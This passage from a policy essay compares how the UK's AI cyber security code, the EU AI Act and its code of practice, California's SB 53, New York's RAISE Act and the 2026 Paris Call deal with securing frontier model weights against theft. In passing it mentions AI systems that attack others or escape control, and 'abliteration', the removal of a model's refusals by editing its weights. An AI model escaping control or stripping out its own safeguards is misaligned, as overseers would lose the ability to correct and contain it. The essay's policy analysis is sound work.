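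Under the one provision that names weights, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where training data or weights "could be confidential". This is firmer than the Seoul promise to "invest", but "proportionate" leaves open which attackers a company should be able to stop, as it did in the catalogue. Confidentiality is also an odd test for a dangerous model, since theft could harm the public whether or not the company considers the weights secret.

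Several other provisions help protect weights without mentioning them. Developers are to keep an inventory of their assets, review who can reach their models, and do development work in separate environments where people have only the access they need. They should also make sure their contracts with cloud companies support these measures. After the consultation, the government added a principle on disposing of data and models properly. This fills a small gap in the catalogue, which had no advice on deleting old copies of weights.

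Weight theft was evidently not the government's main worry, though. It justified separate environments mainly by the need to contain training data. Its examples of threats to plan for were data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data).

The government wrote that the code builds on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines, and the principle on assets has the same title as one of those guidelines. The principle's provisions on tracking assets and restoring a known good state closely resemble the catalogue's, but its listed sources include the NCSC, Amazon, Nvidia and the G7, and not the catalogue. The most likely explanation is that the catalogue's wording reached the code through the guidelines, which share much of it.

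### Why the code stayed voluntary

The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 people and organisations that answered the main question, 80% agreed with the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the security requirements mandatory immediately.

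The government acknowledged the calls for mandatory requirements but decided, "based on the scale of support", to focus on the global standard. This reasoning is weak, because the consultation had asked whether people agreed with a two-part plan, and someone can welcome a voluntary code now while wanting a law later, as a few respondents wrote that they did.

To create the global standard, the UK government (2025) planned to submit the code and an implementation guide to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an industry standards body. It chose ETSI because companies have a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published the code's successor, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later published a version that is a European Standard. Neither step made the requirements compulsory. The standard can still matter if customers write it into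 contracts or a regulator adopts it, but it sets a baseline for all AI systems, well below what a frontier developer needs to keep out a state intelligence service.

### The law the UK promised

In the foreword to the same response, the government also promised legislation that would place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" and build on the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul. A written statement to the UK Parliament named only the Seoul commitments as the basis for the legislation. If the legislation had been enacted, it would have been the clearest case of the Seoul text becoming binding.

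Two weeks later, in February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its main work is testing what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, rather than checking how well companies guard their models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also described recent work with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release, work that would have been unnecessary if the institute had a legal right of access.

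Narayan pointed to different legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The bill protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The government was considering how to extend it to AI, for example by having organisations identify and report near misses. The minister's examples concerned AI systems that attack others or escape control, and did not include theft of weights.

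The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment was meant to help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. So if Parliament passes the amendment, companies will still not know their detailed duties until ministers write the secondary legislation.

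Smith (2026) interprets the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece opposed to how the government was proceeding. Smith says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and sanction those that refused. On this reading, a developer would be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The power to inspect could in principle extend to how a company stores its weights, a power the UK has lacked since 2023, but that would depend on the secondary legislation.

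On 18 November a House of Commons committee still found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps. Weight security isn't one of them by name, but several bear on it:

- no duty to report incidents, so a company need not tell anyone about a theft;
- too few controls on training and internal use, when the weights of an unreleased model already exist;
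- no power to halt deployment;
- weak protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management to know that the controls don't work.

The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible release, though it was thinking of open-weight models rather than leaks.

### Would a British law achieve much?

The UK government seems unpersuaded that independent tests of advanced AI models should be required by law. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that he opposed such a law. He warned that acting alone could restrict British access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) notes that the interview followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the Prime Minister.

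The worry about access has some basis. Smith cites GovAI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But the UK had no frontier AI law, so such a law can explain only part of the difference between Europe and the US.

The worry is also less persuasive for weight security than for testing. A mandatory pre-release test can by itself delay a launch in Britain, whereas a duty to guard the weights covers work the company should be doing anyway. Most large developers already have that duty under EU law, so the extra cost would be small if Britain required the same measures and accepted the same evidence. Jurisdiction is the harder problem, because the UK can set rules for data centres on its own soil and for companies that sell there, but it can't easily inspect servers abroad.

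### The EU's legal duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its explanatory recitals list accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers, and give securing the weights as one remedy.

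The duty began on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The Act gave the European Commission power, from 2 August 2026, to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

"Adequate" is no clearer than "proportionate", but the EU has a separate document that explains it in more detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show compliance another way. Most of the big American developers signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the duty in Article 55 still applies to it.

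A signatory must write down a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. It must then meet that goal with measures that include encryption, staff screening, outside security reviews, a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and limits on what staff and software can extract through internal interfaces. It may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. Protection must continue until the company publishes or securely deletes the weights, so a model doesn't lose coverage merely because better ones appear, as it can under the Seoul definition. Models weaker than one that anyone can already download are exempt.

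These are the most specific binding requirements on weights anywhere, and they set a minimum, which the UK catalogue and the Seoul commitments did not. They are weaker than a March 2025 draft, which specified RAND's SL3, because the final version lets each company set its own goal. Companies have to defend against a determined foreign state only if they expect one to attack.

RAND's scale is therefore a documented source for the EU code. The legal duty did not come from the Seoul commitments, because negotiators had settled the Act's content months before EU governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed in Seoul.

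### California's published promises

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does repeat the phrase. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the bill as of September 2025, and a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) shows that the final law kept this requirement.

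The wording improves on Seoul in one respect, because it covers modification as well as copying, so a company has to explain how it would stop someone from tampering with a model. "Internal or external parties" includes both employees and outsiders, but as in Seoul, nothing indicates how capable those people might be.

The framework duty applies to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The committee's analysts accepted that the threshold may become outdated, because more efficient training could produce a dangerous model with less computing power. From 2027 a state department will recommend updates, but only the legislature can make them.

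SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework but does not set a standard of protection. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It must also review the framework at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce what was only a voluntary promise at Seoul. In 2025, the argument over whether Anthropic's cloud partners could copy Claude's weights took place on an online forum. Had the law been in force then, the question might have gone to California's Attorney General.

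It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague promise is harder to prove false than a precise one. The law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which weakens this incentive but does not remove it. Companies may redact details to protect their cyber security, provided they describe and justify the redaction where possible and keep the full text for five years.

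The maximum civil penalty for a violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version. For the smallest company subject to the framework duty, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A company with ten times that revenue could be fined $150 million in the EU.

The rules on reporting theft are weaker still. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But exfiltration of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under that definition, a company that discovers a criminal group has copied its model doesn't have to report the theft if no one has been hurt, even though a warning would be most useful then. Under the EU code, a signatory would have five days to make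 a first report, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

Before they passed the bill, California lawmakers also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The second change matters for weight security because many of the people who run the machines that store weights are not employed by the developer.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required companies to have cyber security safeguards in place before training a frontier model. Requiring safeguards before training was also the catalogue's best idea about weights, though nothing in the committee's history of the bill connects the two. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

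The origins of SB 53 are better documented. The committee names SB 1047, the EU AI Act and a report by a California working group as the bill's inspirations. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, also said in a press release that it "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning promises by developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All four had made the White House promise in 2023 and repeated it in Seoul in the same words. The law clearly derives from that promise, but the wording doesn't show whether the drafters took it from Washington or Seoul.

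New York followed California in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Under the terms announced at the signing, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These terms take effect on 1 January 2027.

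### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the UK, signed a declaration on AI safety with nine companies. The French presidency's version is *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories. Five of the companies (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) had also signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

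The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for their declaration, but they left out the clause on weights. "Security" in the title mostly refers to evaluations, incident reports and dangerous uses of AI. The companies promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes stolen copies. They also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a way of removing a model's refusals by editing its weights. A thief could do this, though the declaration raises it in connection with open-weight models.

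Two passages in the declaration could still help protect weights. The signatories want to share timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which would surely include a theft of frontier weights, and governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers. Beyond that, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would be useful. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. That criticism is hard to dispute on weights, because the declaration contains no promise about them that could be enforced.

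The declaration is also hard to reconcile with British policy. The UK joined others in committing to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", overseen by national authorities and with independent evaluation. Four weeks later, its Business Secretary rejected a law requiring independent tests. Without legislation, companies would be free to ignore the standards, though the government could reply that a country can recognise standards without legislating for them.

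| | UK code | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2025, voluntary | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | November 2026, voluntary |
| Who is covered | Anyone who adopts it | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Nine companies and nine governments |
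| Duty on weights | "Proportionate protections" | Adequate protection; detailed measures for signatories | Publish practices and follow them | None |
| Attacker in view | Not stated | Outside non-state groups and insiders, at least | Internal or external parties | Not stated |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million | None |
| Source shown by wording or drafting history | NCSC guidelines | RAND's scale, in a draft of the code | Companies' voluntary commitments, SB 1047, EU AI Act | Cites Seoul, without its weight clause |

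None of the binding texts can be traced to the UK catalogue. Some of its ideas have reappeared, but similar ideas were already circulating in Brussels, in California and at RAND, so resemblance alone is little evidence of influence. The UK itself has moved slowly, as its handling of near misses shows. In October 2023 the government asked companies to report them to the authorities voluntarily, and in October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how organisations could identify and report them.
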